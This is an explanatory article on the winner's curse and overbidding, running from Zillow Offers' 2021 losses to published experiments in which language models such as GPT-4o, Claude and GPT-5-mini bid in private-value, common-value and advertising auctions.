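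The American housing market sped up in this way before Zillow Offers collapsed. In June 2021 the typical home found a buyer in less than 30 days in about 67% of metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues argue that iBuyers needed to buy fewer homes in these conditions, but Zillow bought more. Their sales data end in 2018, so they base this argument on their model rather than on the homes Zillow bought in 2021. They decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded.

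### What Zillow lost

Zillow's stock of homes grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to its filings with the American financial regulator. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Part of the backlog arose because Zillow could not find enough workers to renovate the homes. By 1 November it was trying to sell about 7,000 of them to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

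The next day, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its roughly 10,000 homes by $304 million, or about $30,000 each, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for.

Journalists often confuse this write-down with other measures of the loss. The table's figures come from the closure announcement, the annual report and the shareholder letter that Zillow (2022) published the following February. Zillow's Homes segment contained Zillow Offers and a small business that handled the paperwork for home sales.

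| 2021 | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-downs of homes | $304 million | $93 million | $408 million |
| Homes segment, loss before tax | $422 million | $342 million | $881 million |
| Homes segment, adjusted loss | $381 million | $206 million | $650 million |
| Whole company, net loss | $328 million | $261 million | $528 million |
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 8,353 | 15,436 |

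The segment's losses already include the write-downs, so adding the two figures would count the write-downs twice. The adjusted loss leaves out interest, staff shares, restructuring and some other costs. The whole company lost less than the segment because its advertising business was profitable.

Michigan Public reported a third-quarter loss of $304 million from Zillow Offers, but that was only the write-down. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported more than $380 million, which matches the adjusted loss. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the write-down at more than half a billion dollars, which matches Zillow's November forecast. Zillow had expected to write down another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but homes sold for more than it had predicted and the write-downs came to only $93 million.

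The write-downs measure overpayment better than the $881 million loss, which also includes the cost of staff, marketing, borrowing and closing the business. The segment had already lost $320 million in 2020, even though Zillow sold its homes that year for slightly more than it had spent on buying and renovating them. But the write-downs are partly a forecast, since they depend on what Zillow expected its unsold homes to sell for.

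Zillow also reported that it lost an average of $24,738 on each home it sold in the fourth quarter, or 6.2% of the sale price, after renovation, holding and selling costs but before interest. Two quarters earlier it had made 5.8%.

### Selection, forecasting or expansion?

Zillow blamed its forecasts. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reported that Barton told investors the company had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to make the business safe. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said on the earnings call that a good first quarter had persuaded Zillow to buy homes faster. Prices were then rising faster than its models predicted. Later in the year they rose much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid too much.

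An error in forecasting the whole market explains the sudden change better than adverse selection alone. Owners knew more about their homes than Zillow did throughout, yet Zillow's returns fell by 12 percentage points in two quarters. A forecasting error would make almost every offer too high at once, including offers to owners who knew nothing special about their homes.

The investors put more of the blame on managers. They allege that Zillow missed its buying targets in June 2021 because its algorithms underestimated the rise in home prices, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. In the complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), the investors say that managers added "overlays" to the algorithm's prices to buy more homes, and that this caused Zillow to overpay significantly.

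Zillow does not seem to deny using overlays. It argued that it did not reveal them until November 2021, too late to support the investors' claim, according to an appeals court ruling that it submitted to the US Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026). How much the overlays added to its losses remains in dispute.

If the investors are right, much of the overpayment came from failing to shade bids. In the earlier example, an iBuyer that deducts $30,000 buys from one owner in six and pays $5,000 less than the home is worth. An overlay of $20,000, or 5% of the home's value, cuts the deduction to $10,000, so the iBuyer buys from half of the owners and pays $5,000 too much. Managers with a buying target might mistake the tripling of purchases for success until they try to resell the homes.

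A forecast that is $20,000 too high has the same effect. If the forecast is $10,000 too low, the iBuyer buys nothing, because its highest offer is only $390,000. Forecasting errors therefore don't cancel out over time. Suppose an iBuyer's offers are 5% too low in one quarter, when it buys 1,000 homes, and 5% too high in the next, when it buys 3,000. Its forecasts are right on average, but it has overpaid by an average of 2.5% on the homes it bought. This is adverse selection between quarters instead of between homes, and it may help explain why Zillow bought so many homes just when its offers were too high.

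Zillow's competitors also bought from well-informed owners in a fast market, but Buchak and colleagues note that these firms appeared to cut back their purchases in late 2021. This suggests that Zillow's decision to expand caused much of its losses. Adverse selection probably made the losses worse, but Zillow's accounts can't show by how much because they cover only the homes it bought. A proper test would also track the homes whose owners refused an offer. If those homes later sold for more than Zillow had offered, while the homes it bought sold for less than it had paid, owners' better information was the main problem. If both groups sold for less than Zillow's offers, the offers were too high across the market.

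## Do language models overbid when they know what the item is worth to them?

A bidder in a private-value auction knows exactly what the item is worth to it, whereas Zillow had to guess what each home would sell for. If the bidder still pays too much, it has misjudged how to bid.

Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Several of them bid well above the equilibrium bid in first-price auctions, though rarely above what the item was worth to them. The most detailed test included one reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and its bids almost exactly matched theory.

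### A test of five models

Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran that test and published the results in 2025 as *Learning from Synthetic Labs*. They heavily revised and retitled the paper in September 2026. The revision covers OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B. GPT-5-mini is the only reasoning model among them.

Each auction has three bidders, all run by the same model. The software queries the model separately for each bidder, so the bidders can't talk to one another. In the main experiments, they bid against each other only once. The prompt asks each bidder for a short plan and then a bid that maximises its expected profit.

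Shah and colleagues score a model by the average distance between its bids and the equilibrium bids, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. In a first-price auction with three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value. Someone who always bid their full value would score 50%. For example, if the item were worth 60 to them, they would bid 60, which is 50% more than the equilibrium bid of 40.

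The figures for people are less reliable. Shah and colleagues did not have the original bids from the human experiments, so they simulated bids that match the averages and frequencies in published papers.

| | First-price: average error | First-price: misses above equilibrium | Second-price: average error | Second-price: bids above value | Second-price: bids below value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
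| People (reconstructed) | 24.8% | 68% | 5.6% | 67% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 86% | 8.7% | 13% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 98% | 9.7% | 49% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 90% | 3.0% | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | no misses | 0.2% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 18% | 54.9% | 6% | 90% |

A bid counts as a miss, or as above or below value, only if it differs from the equilibrium bid by more than 2%. GPT-4o made about 280 usable bids in each format and the other models about 90.

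### First-price auctions

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overbid. Their scores imply that on average they bid roughly 80 to 85% of what the item is worth to them, whereas the equilibrium bid is 67%.

This is an expensive mistake. Suppose that values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 and that both rivals bid two-thirds of their values. A bidder with a value of 60 should bid 40, which wins 36% of the time and earns 20 with each win, for an average profit of 7.2. If it bids 51, or 85% of its value, it wins 59% of the time but earns only 9 with each win. Its average profit falls to 5.3.

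Overbidding by rivals doesn't justify the higher bid. If both rivals also bid 85% of their values, the bidder still does best by offering 40, which earns it 4.4 on average, compared with 3.2 for a bid of 51. This is because the chance of beating two such rivals still rises with the square of the bid, as it does in equilibrium. When all three bidders offer 85% of their values, the winner's average profit is about 11, compared with 25 in equilibrium, and the seller collects the difference.

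Bids above the bidder's own value were rare. In the 2025 version, where OpenAI's GPT-4 models bid in repeated auctions, 4% of first-price bids exceeded the bidder's value. Another 13% equaled it, so they could not earn the bidder a profit.

Llama-3-8B, by contrast, usually bid too low when it missed the equilibrium bid, so it would seldom overpay but would often lose items it could have bought at a profit.

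GPT-5-mini made no misses. The two-thirds rule is a standard textbook result for this kind of auction, so the model's score doesn't show how well it would bid in auctions without a textbook answer. It still made large errors in Shah and colleagues' common-value auctions.

### Second-price auctions

People often bid more than an item is worth to them in second-price auctions, although bidding exactly that value is best. The human figures come from an experiment by Kagel and Levin (1993), in which 67% of bids were above the bidder's value.

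GPT-4o and Gemini erred mostly by bidding too low. GPT-4o bid below its value more than half the time. In separate runs with the same rules, its bids averaged about 12% below value and Gemini's about 5% below. Gemini never bid more than 2% above its value, and about three-quarters of its bids were within 2% of it.

Claude was the exception, as about half of its bids were above value. Shah and colleagues also ran second-price auctions with correlated values, so a bidder with a high value could expect its rivals to have high values too. Each bidder still knew its own value, and bidding that value was still best. Claude overbid less often in these auctions, with about 29% of its bids above value and most of the rest below it. GPT-4o and Gemini again mostly bid too low, and GPT-5-mini had an average error of 1.4%, its largest in any private-value format.

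Errors of this size cost a bidder little. In the earlier example, a bidder with a value of 60 earns 7.2 on average by bidding 60 against two rivals who bid their values. If it bids 54 or 66 instead, a 10% error, it earns about 7.0. A 10% error costs about as much in a first-price auction, so the models' greater losses in that format came from much larger errors.

### How human are these errors?

In the 2025 version, Shah and colleagues concluded that language models bid much like risk-averse people. A risk-averse bidder accepts a smaller profit in return for a better chance of winning. Suppose it cares about the square root of its profit, so that earning 40 is only twice as good as earning 10. Against two rivals who each bid a fixed fraction of their value, it chooses the bid b that maximises

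√(v − b) × b²,

which is 80% of its value v. This is close to what GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini bid in first-price auctions, although the prompt told them to maximise expected profit and a risk-averse bidder would not be following that instruction.

Risk aversion can't explain why GPT-4o bids too low in second-price auctions. A bidder who bids its own value in these auctions can never lose money, so even a very cautious one has no reason to bid less. The 2025 version suggested that the models might be unusually loss-averse, but the same objection applies.

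A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o tends to bid somewhat below its value whatever the rules. It bid roughly 80 to 85% of its value in first-price auctions, above the 67% that is optimal in theory, and about 90% in second-price auctions, below the optimal 100%.

Results from third-price auctions in the 2025 version fit this explanation. The highest bidder wins but pays only the third-highest bid, so the equilibrium bid with three bidders is twice the bidder's value. Only 27% of the GPT-4 models' bids exceeded the bidder's value. The rules capped bids at 99, but bidders could still double any value below 50. Claude and Gemini distinguished more clearly between first-price and second-price auctions, so the explanation fits them less well.

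In the revised version, Shah and colleagues drop the claim that models bid like risk-averse people and conclude that language models "do not replicate human auction behavior". GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini resemble people mainly in making larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. GPT-5-mini hardly makes errors in either, and Llama-3-8B does worse in second-price auctions.

Even the close match between people and models in first-price auctions is partly due to different group sizes. The models bid in groups of three, but the human figures come from groups of five, where the equilibrium bid is 80% of value. In the reconstruction, people bid close to full value. Bidding full value gives an error of 25% in a group of five, but would give an error of 50% in a group of three. On these figures, the models bid further below value than people did, despite their similar scores.

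The reconstruction also seems internally inconsistent, because it places about a third of people's erroneous bids in first-price auctions below equilibrium. Shah and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of human and model errors, and use the human figures only for the direction of errors and the order of difficulty.

### Repetition and feedback

GPT-4o did not bid more accurately after seeing the results of earlier auctions. Shah and colleagues had it bid in 15 rounds, with the results of earlier rounds in its prompt. In first-price auctions, its average error was 25.2% over the first five rounds and the same over the last five. In second-price auctions, its average error rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, a change small enough to be chance. Playing more rounds does not change the model itself, so it could improve only by using the history in its prompt.

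The error in first-price auctions doesn't come from randomness in how the model picks its words either. Developers adjust this randomness with a setting called temperature, and GPT-4o's average error was 28.1% at a low temperature, 27.6% at a medium one and 25.0% at a high one. Its error in second-price auctions varied more, between 8.7% and 14.8%.

Some other models do respond to feedback that directly shows the mistake. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave 11 models nine experiments from research on how managers make decisions. One was a first-price auction that Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok designed in 2008 to study regret.

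In this auction, a bidder can regret losing or regret overpaying. Suppose a bidder values the item at 80 and bids 50, and a rival wins with 58. The bidder could have won at a profit, and the software reports a missed opportunity of 22, the difference between the bidder's value and the winning bid. If the bidder instead bids 60 and wins while the next bid is 45, it has paid 15 more than it needed to. Some bidders see only the missed opportunities, which encourage them to bid more, while others also see how much they overpaid, which encourages them to bid less. People bid less, on average, when they see both figures.

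Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 bidders with each model. Each bidder faced two computerised rivals that drew new values for every auction and always bid two-thirds of their value, though this was not in the prompt. The bidder made 100 decisions, and the software applied each one to ten auctions before reporting the results. The bidder's own value stayed the same for 20 decisions in a row, which should have made it easier to learn from the feedback.

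Like people, five of the 11 models lowered their bids when they saw both figures: DeepSeek-V3, the largest of three Llama models and the three largest of four Qwen models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, the two smaller Llama models and the smallest Qwen model showed no clear effect. None of the 11 was a reasoning model.

We can't tell from these results which models overbid, because Zhang and colleagues compared the models with people rather than with the best bid against the computerised rivals, which is two-thirds of value. A model that lowered its bids in response to feedback could still have bid too much, or it could have started below the best bid and moved further from it.

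Models that react to feedback as people do also don't necessarily bid as people do. GPT-4o mini and Llama's 8B version, whose bids were closest to people's overall, did not show the effect. The largest Llama model did, but its bids were much further from people's, mainly because its average bid was too different from theirs.

### Bidding with a limited budget

Real buyers usually have many things to buy and a limited budget. In 2023, Chen, Yuan and colleagues built an early test of this situation, the Auction Arena, in which bidders with fixed budgets competed for a series of items. GPT-4 was fairly good at managing its money and sticking to its goals, but simpler methods sometimes did better.

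*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) had 20 newer and older models compete as retailers in one market. Each retailer started with 22,500. In each of six periods, it bid for stock in sealed first-price auctions, then set its retail prices and wrote an advertising slogan. The supplier offered 1,000 units of eight products, with minimum prices from 50 to 2,000. At those prices the stock cost 300,000, less than the 450,000 the retailers started with between them.

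This is only loosely a private-value auction. The stock is worth what a retailer can resell it for, which depends on its customers and its rivals' prices, so the retailer has to estimate that value.

Zheng and colleagues scored each retailer's bidding by multiplying two fractions. The first is the share of its requested units that the retailer won, and the second is the minimum price of those units divided by what it paid. A retailer that wins every unit it requested at the minimum price scores 1.

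Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about 0.79. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so these two models paid at most about 26% above the minimum price on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.70, so it paid at most about 43% above the minimum. None of the other 17 models scored above 0.45. A score that low could mean that a model paid far too much, or that it bid too low and won very little.

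Judging by the sales figures, winning too little seems to have been the more common problem. Customers who tried to buy from those 17 retailers found them out of stock at least about 90% of the time. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, never submitted a valid bid. Only one of the 20 made a loss on average, and it lost 58, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro made a profit of 36,589.

But a retailer could overpay for stock it never sells and still show a profit, because Zheng and colleagues deduct the cost of a product only when the retailer sells it, and they charge nothing for storage.

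The clearest hint of overpayment comes from o3. It met a larger share of its customers' demand than any other model, but kept only 9.7% of its revenue as profit, compared with 16.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zheng and colleagues suggest that o3 bid aggressively and gave up profit to secure more stock. Low retail prices would also have reduced its profit margin.

Market-Bench also tests whether models stay within their budgets. If a retailer's bids add up to more than its budget, the software rejects them and the retailer gets no stock. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but their paper includes an example of a model bidding too much. With 22,500 to spend, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 51 per unit for 110 units each of two products and 151 per unit for 75 units of a third, for a total of 22,545. This was in the first of two bidding rounds, and only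 the final bids count, so the model still had a chance to correct the error.

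## Do language models fall into the winner's curse?

A bidder for a common-value item has to estimate what the item is worth, then allow for the chance that the estimate was too high, which winning makes more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this badly in the experiments of Shah and colleagues and usually lost money. But its losses in first-price auctions are too large for the winner's curse alone to explain. GPT-4o seems to have made the cruder mistake of treating a very noisy signal as the item's value.

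### GPT-4o's losses

Shah and colleagues had four to seven copies of GPT-4o bid against one another. Each copy saw the true value with random noise of up to 20 added or subtracted. The published statistics imply 50 auctions for each combination of auction format and group size.

| Number of bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | First-price: winners who made a profit | Second-price: winner's average profit | Second-price: winners who made a profit |
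|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| Five | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
| Six | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| Seven | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Winners did better in second-price auctions, but in both formats they did worse as the number of bidders grew, as happens when bidders don't allow for the fact that the winner is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

GPT-4o did bid below its signal. With noise of up to 20, the highest signal exceeds the item's true value by an average of 12.0 with four bidders, 13.3 with five, 14.3 with six and 15.0 with seven. A winner that bid its signal in a first-price auction would lose those amounts on average. GPT-4o lost about 9 less in every case, so if the bidder with the highest signal won, it bid about 9 below its signal. That deduction hardly changed with the number of rivals, even though the overestimate grew by 3 between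 four bidders and seven.

Shah and colleagues compare these results with human losses of about 1.68 with four bidders and 3.68 with seven. They attribute the figures to Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment, but the experienced people in that experiment did much better. The figures look more like those from Levin, Kagel and Richard's study, where beginners lost 1.32 with four bidders and 3.75 with seven.

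The beginners' signals were less noisy, off by at most 12 in either direction. As a share of the maximum noise, the beginners lost 11% with four bidders and 31% with seven, while GPT-4o lost 13% and 28%. On this measure, GPT-4o did about as badly as people who had never seen such an auction, even though its prompt gave a range for the item's value that was much narrower than the noise, which should have made its losses easier to avoid.

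### Scores for five models

Shah and colleagues also tested all five models in common-value auctions with three bidders. They scored these auctions by how far profits were from a theoretical benchmark, whereas the private-value scores measure bids, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

| | First-price: deviation | Second-price: deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 40.6% |
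| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7% | 32.3% |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, had the lowest score in both formats. Even so, it was far from the benchmark, whereas it had bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value.

These scores don't show whether GPT-5-mini overpaid. Shah and colleagues report the direction of errors only for private-value auctions, and give actual profits and losses only for GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini could have bid too little. In the textbook equilibrium for a first-price auction, bidders deduct the maximum noise from their signal, which here means bidding 10 on a signal of 30. The item is always worth at least 20, so a model that applied this rule without checking the range of possible values would bid far too low and seldom win.

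The benchmark may have a similar problem. The paper gives Kagel and Levin's formula for the equilibrium bid, but that formula doesn't hold for any signal when values run only from 20 to 29. If the researchers used it to set the benchmark, even a perfect bidder would not have matched the benchmark.

Small differences between the models mean little, because all except GPT-4o bid in only about 30 auctions per format, and GPT-4o's first-price score was 39.0% at a low temperature, 60.0% at medium and 42.9% at high. Llama-3-8B, which bid far worse than the others in private-value second-price auctions, scored about the same as Gemini here.

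### A signal with almost no information

In the revised design, the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 20 to 29, and the noise anywhere from −20 to 20. Suppose a bidder sees a signal of 35. The value could be 20 with noise of 15, 29 with noise of 6, or anything in between, all equally likely. The bidder therefore learns nothing about the value from this signal, and its best estimate is still 24.5, the middle of the range.

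This holds for every signal from 9 to 40, which is more than three-quarters of them. Only signals below 9 or above 40 narrow the range. At a signal of 45, for example, the best estimate rises to 27.

Winning gives a bidder only a little information. A bidder with a signal of 36 should lower its estimate from 24.5 to 23.9 if its signal is the highest of four, and to 23.3 if it is the highest of seven. Sensible bidders would therefore all bid in the low twenties, and the winner's curse could cost them very little.

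A cursed bidder, who uses the stated range but ignores what winning implies, would bid at most 24.5 on most signals. Even if every bidder in a first-price auction bid their full estimate, the winner would lose an average of only 0.6 with four bidders and 0.9 with seven, whereas GPT-4o lost 2.54 with four and 5.55 with seven.

GPT-4o must often have bid more than 29, the most the item could be worth. The item's value averages 24.5, so losses of 5.46 and 5.55 imply average winning bids of 29.96 and 30.05. The winning bids could have averaged 29 or less only if the values drawn in 50 auctions happened to average about 23.5 or lower, and the chance of that is below 1%.

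Shah and colleagues present the losses as the winner's curse and don't make this comparison, which is a calculation from their published design and results. It suggests that GPT-4o took its signal at face value and then shaded its bid, much as it does when the number in its prompt is a private value. A simple rule comes close to the actual averages:

| Winner's average profit | Four bidders | Five | Six | Seven |
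|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, GPT-4o | −2.5 | −4.4 | −5.5 | −5.6 |
| First-price, bids of 75% of the signal | −2.9 | −3.9 | −4.6 | −5.1 |
| Second-price, GPT-4o | +1.3 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Second-price, bids of 80% of the signal | +1.7 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −3.1 |

The rule is only an approximation. For instance, it predicts that about 9% of winners would profit in first-price auctions with seven bidders, but none did.

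Erratic bidding could also push the winning bid above 29. If GPT-4o's bids were unrelated to its signals and scattered around 24.5 with a standard deviation of 4, the highest of seven bids would average 29.9. But the same scatter would produce an average loss of 1.2 in second-price auctions with four bidders, where GPT-4o made a profit of 1.30. Scatter may have added to the losses, but it doesn't explain the results in both formats as well as the face-value rule does.

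GPT-4o is not alone in bidding more than a cursed bidder would, since people did so too in some of Ngangoué and Schotter's auctions.

### Did the larger auctions use the same range?

This argument depends on the range of 20 to 29, which Shah and colleagues give in their general description of the design. They say they varied only the number of bidders, from four to seven, but they don't repeat the range with those results.

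In the 2025 version of the paper, the value could be anything from 20 to 79, with the same noise. If the larger auctions also used that wider range, a winning bid of 30 would be unremarkable, and the losses could come from the ordinary winner's curse.

The spread of the profits makes this unlikely. With the wider range, the value varies a great deal, and the signals bidders use to estimate it are often far off. If the bidder with the highest signal wins and bids rise linearly with signals, the standard deviation of the winner's profit would be at least 6.1 with four bidders and 4.3 with seven, whatever the slope. The reported figures are 3.87 and 2.93. Profits can vary that little with the narrower range, because the value hardly changes from one auction to the next.

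On the same assumptions, the spread implies that GPT-4o raised its bid by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for each increase of 1 in its signal. A cursed bidder wouldn't raise its bid between signals of 9 and 40. The individual bids would answer both questions, but the paper reports only averages and spreads for these auctions.

The 2025 experiments can't easily distinguish the two mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4 models bid in second-price auctions with two to six bidders. As the groups grew, the median profit fell and more winners lost money. Shah and colleagues concluded that the models bid their signals without adjusting them up or down. But about a third of the signals were between 40 and 59, where the signal was also the best estimate of the value before allowing for selection. In that range, a cursed bidder and one who took the signal at face value would have made the same bid.

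### How to separate the two mistakes

The right fix for a bidding agent depends on which error it makes. If it ignores selection, its bids should account for what winning implies about the item's value. An agent that takes its signal at face value would overpay even for an item that nobody else wanted, so it should combine the signal with prior information about the value.

A better experiment would give the model the same signal in different auctions, changing only the range of possible values and the number of rivals. Second-price auctions suit this best because a cursed bidder bids the expected value given its own signal, as in Cohen and Li's theory.

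Suppose the signal is 40 and the noise is again up to 20 in either direction. The three kinds of bidder would then bid as follows:

| Second-price bid on a signal of 40 | Value from 20 to 29, four bidders | Value from 20 to 29, seven bidders | Value from 0 to 200, four bidders | Value from 0 to 200, seven bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the signal at face value | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cursed: uses the range but ignores selection | 24.5 | 24.5 | 40 | 40 |
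| Equilibrium bid | 24.1 | 23.6 | 30 | 25.7 |

If the model's bid stays the same when the range changes, the model is ignoring the range. If its bid changes with the range but not with the number of rivals, the model is ignoring selection. The narrow range is a poor test of selection because the cursed and equilibrium bids differ by less than 1 there, compared with 10 or more in the wide range.

The experiment should also vary how the prompt describes the signal. In their common-value prompt, Shah and colleagues call it the bidder's "perceived value", although they also explain the noise. A model might rely less on the signal if the prompt described it as an estimate or a reading from an unreliable instrument.

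The game about buying a company, which Holt and Sherman used with people, would test selection on its own because the buyer gets no signal to take at face value. A cursed buyer offers too much in one of their two versions and too little in the other. In a third version, with values from 1 to 3, a cursed buyer and a sound one would both offer 2, so it would serve as a control. A model that simply tends to bid high would offer too much in all three.

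### Other tests and newer models

No published study appears to have tested language models in the company game, or to have run a common-value test on any named model released in 2026. The newest model with published results seems to be GPT-5-mini, from August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so the losses above come from an older generation.

The other evidence on common-value auctions is thinner. An early version of Shah and colleagues' work, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, covered these auctions with GPT-4. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* had ChatGPT and DeepSeek models bid against programs that stood in for humans, and some of these programs followed the equilibrium rule. The models shaded their bids somewhat, but still bid too aggressively on high valuations and suffered the winner's curse. They also responded little to the likelihood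 that a low valuation was an underestimate.

A bidder who took its signal at face value would make both mistakes. When the range of values is known, the highest signals are probably too high and the lowest too low, even before anyone wins. A bidder who used the range would correct for both. But a cursed bidder could also appear to bid too aggressively on high signals, so the pattern is only weak evidence that bidders take their signals at face value.

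Seeing the outcomes of earlier auctions made these models' winner's curse less severe, though they may just have learned to bid less after losing money. GPT-4o, by contrast, did not improve with feedback in Shah and colleagues' repeated private-value auctions.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also found that the equilibrium bid may no longer be the best reply to language models, especially when the models bid aggressively. The earlier second-price example, with four bidders and noise of up to 12, shows how this can happen. In equilibrium, everyone deducts 6 from their signal. If the three rivals instead bid their full signals, a price of 100 means that the strongest rival's signal was 100, rather than 106 as in equilibrium. Winning at that price therefore suggests that the item is worth less, and the best deduction rises from 6 to 8. A bidder who still deducts 6, assuming that its rivals do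 the same, would pay too much.

Two experiments from 2026 show newer models making related mistakes, although neither tests the winner's curse. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) ran 242 games that combined auctions, bluffing and bargaining over 50 to 60 turns. They tested seven inexpensive language models and three simple rule-based programs. Overbidding recurred among the models, and two of the programs beat most of them. A player's final rank was more closely related to how efficiently it spent its money than to how much it spent.

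In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over a single item and sometimes tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own value or cost. In one negotiation between two copies, the item cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer, and both knew that some price would profit them both. A safeguard blocked the deal they reached, so neither gained anything. If a 2026 model can make this mistake with a known value, we shouldn't assume that newer models handle uncertain values well. But bargaining with a limited number of messages adds other pressures, such as the risk of ending without a deal.

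### When rivals use the same model

In Shah and colleagues' auctions, software drew the noise in each bidder's signal independently. A real buyer may instead ask a language model to estimate the value from photographs, technical reports or past sales. If rival buyers use the same model on the same material, their estimates will tend to have the same errors.

To see what this does to an auction, split the error in each estimate into two parts:

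estimate = true value + shared error + individual error

Each bidder's total error combines a shared error, which is the same for all bidders, with an individual error, which differs between them. Suppose that both are normally distributed and that the total error always has a standard deviation of 10. If the shared error accounts for three-quarters of the variance, it has a standard deviation of 8.7, the individual error has one of 5, and the correlation between any two bidders' total errors is 0.75.

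The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so with independent errors the highest estimate is 10.3 too high on average. With a correlation of 0.75, it is only 5.1 too high, because the shared error shifts every estimate equally and the auction selects only on the individual error.

| Correlation between bidders' errors | Average overestimate in the highest of four estimates | Standard deviation of the shared error | Standard deviation of the error in the average of all four |
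|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.50 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.75 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The winner's curse is thus weaker when bidders use the same model, but the model's error carries over fully into the price. If the model overvalues a gas field by 8, all four estimates rise by 8, and so does the winning bid. Bidders can lower their bids to allow for the highest estimate tending to win, but this doesn't correct the shared error, which affects every estimate equally.

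Shared errors also make rivals' bids less informative. In a clock auction, a bidder with an unusually high estimate can normally learn that it may be too high when its rivals drop out at lower prices. When the estimates share most of their error, the rivals drop out at similar prices, so the estimates seem to confirm one another even if they are all too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, averaging all four estimates would reduce the standard deviation of the error only from 10 to 9.

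Smaller individual errors would also leave sound bidders with less profit to offset a shared error. In the earlier first-price example with four bidders and e = 12, each bidder deducts 12 from its signal and the winner makes 4.8 on average. If individual errors are at most 6, the equilibrium deduction falls to 6 and the average profit to 2.4. A shared overestimate of 5 would then turn that profit into an average loss of 2.6.

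Shared errors may balance out over many purchases if the model overvalues some items and undervalues others, but only if its users win both kinds equally often. Suppose an item is worth 100 and the model's estimate is equally likely to be 108 or 92. Three buyers bid the model's estimate, while a fourth has better information and always bids 97. When the estimate is 108, one of the three wins and overpays by 8. When it is 92, the fourth buyer wins and makes 3. The model's users win only when it overvalues the item, so the shared error exposes all of them to the winner's curse.

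Companies that choose different models may not avoid the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The average rose from 0.77 to 0.78 when the researchers dropped questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The researchers give a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

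With a correlation of 0.77, the highest of four estimates in the example above would be 4.9 too high, but valuations may not behave like forecasts. If the error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, forecasts of yes-or-no events can have correlated errors even when the forecasters share no mistaken belief. For example, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question will both be 50 points too low whenever the event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated. Estimates of a gas field's size don't have this problem.

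*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models shared wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or underlying architecture. They also did so when both were individually accurate, which suggests that better models are converging on the same errors. Buyers who each choose the most accurate model available may therefore end up with estimates that are wrong in the same direction.

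## How do language models lose money when they bid for advertising?

In published tests, language models have lost money on advertising by bidding too high or too low. Small reasoning models often picked too high a bid from a short list, even though the prompt gave the value of winning and the chance that each bid would win. A model that was prompted to run whole campaigns bid too low and left a quarter of its budget unspent.

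### How advertisers bid

When someone opens a web page or app, software can auction the chance to show them an advert. Advertisers call this chance an impression. Each auction takes milliseconds, and a large platform may run millions a day, so nobody can set every bid by hand. Advertisers instead choose a budget and a target, such as a maximum average cost per sale, and leave the bids to an automated system.

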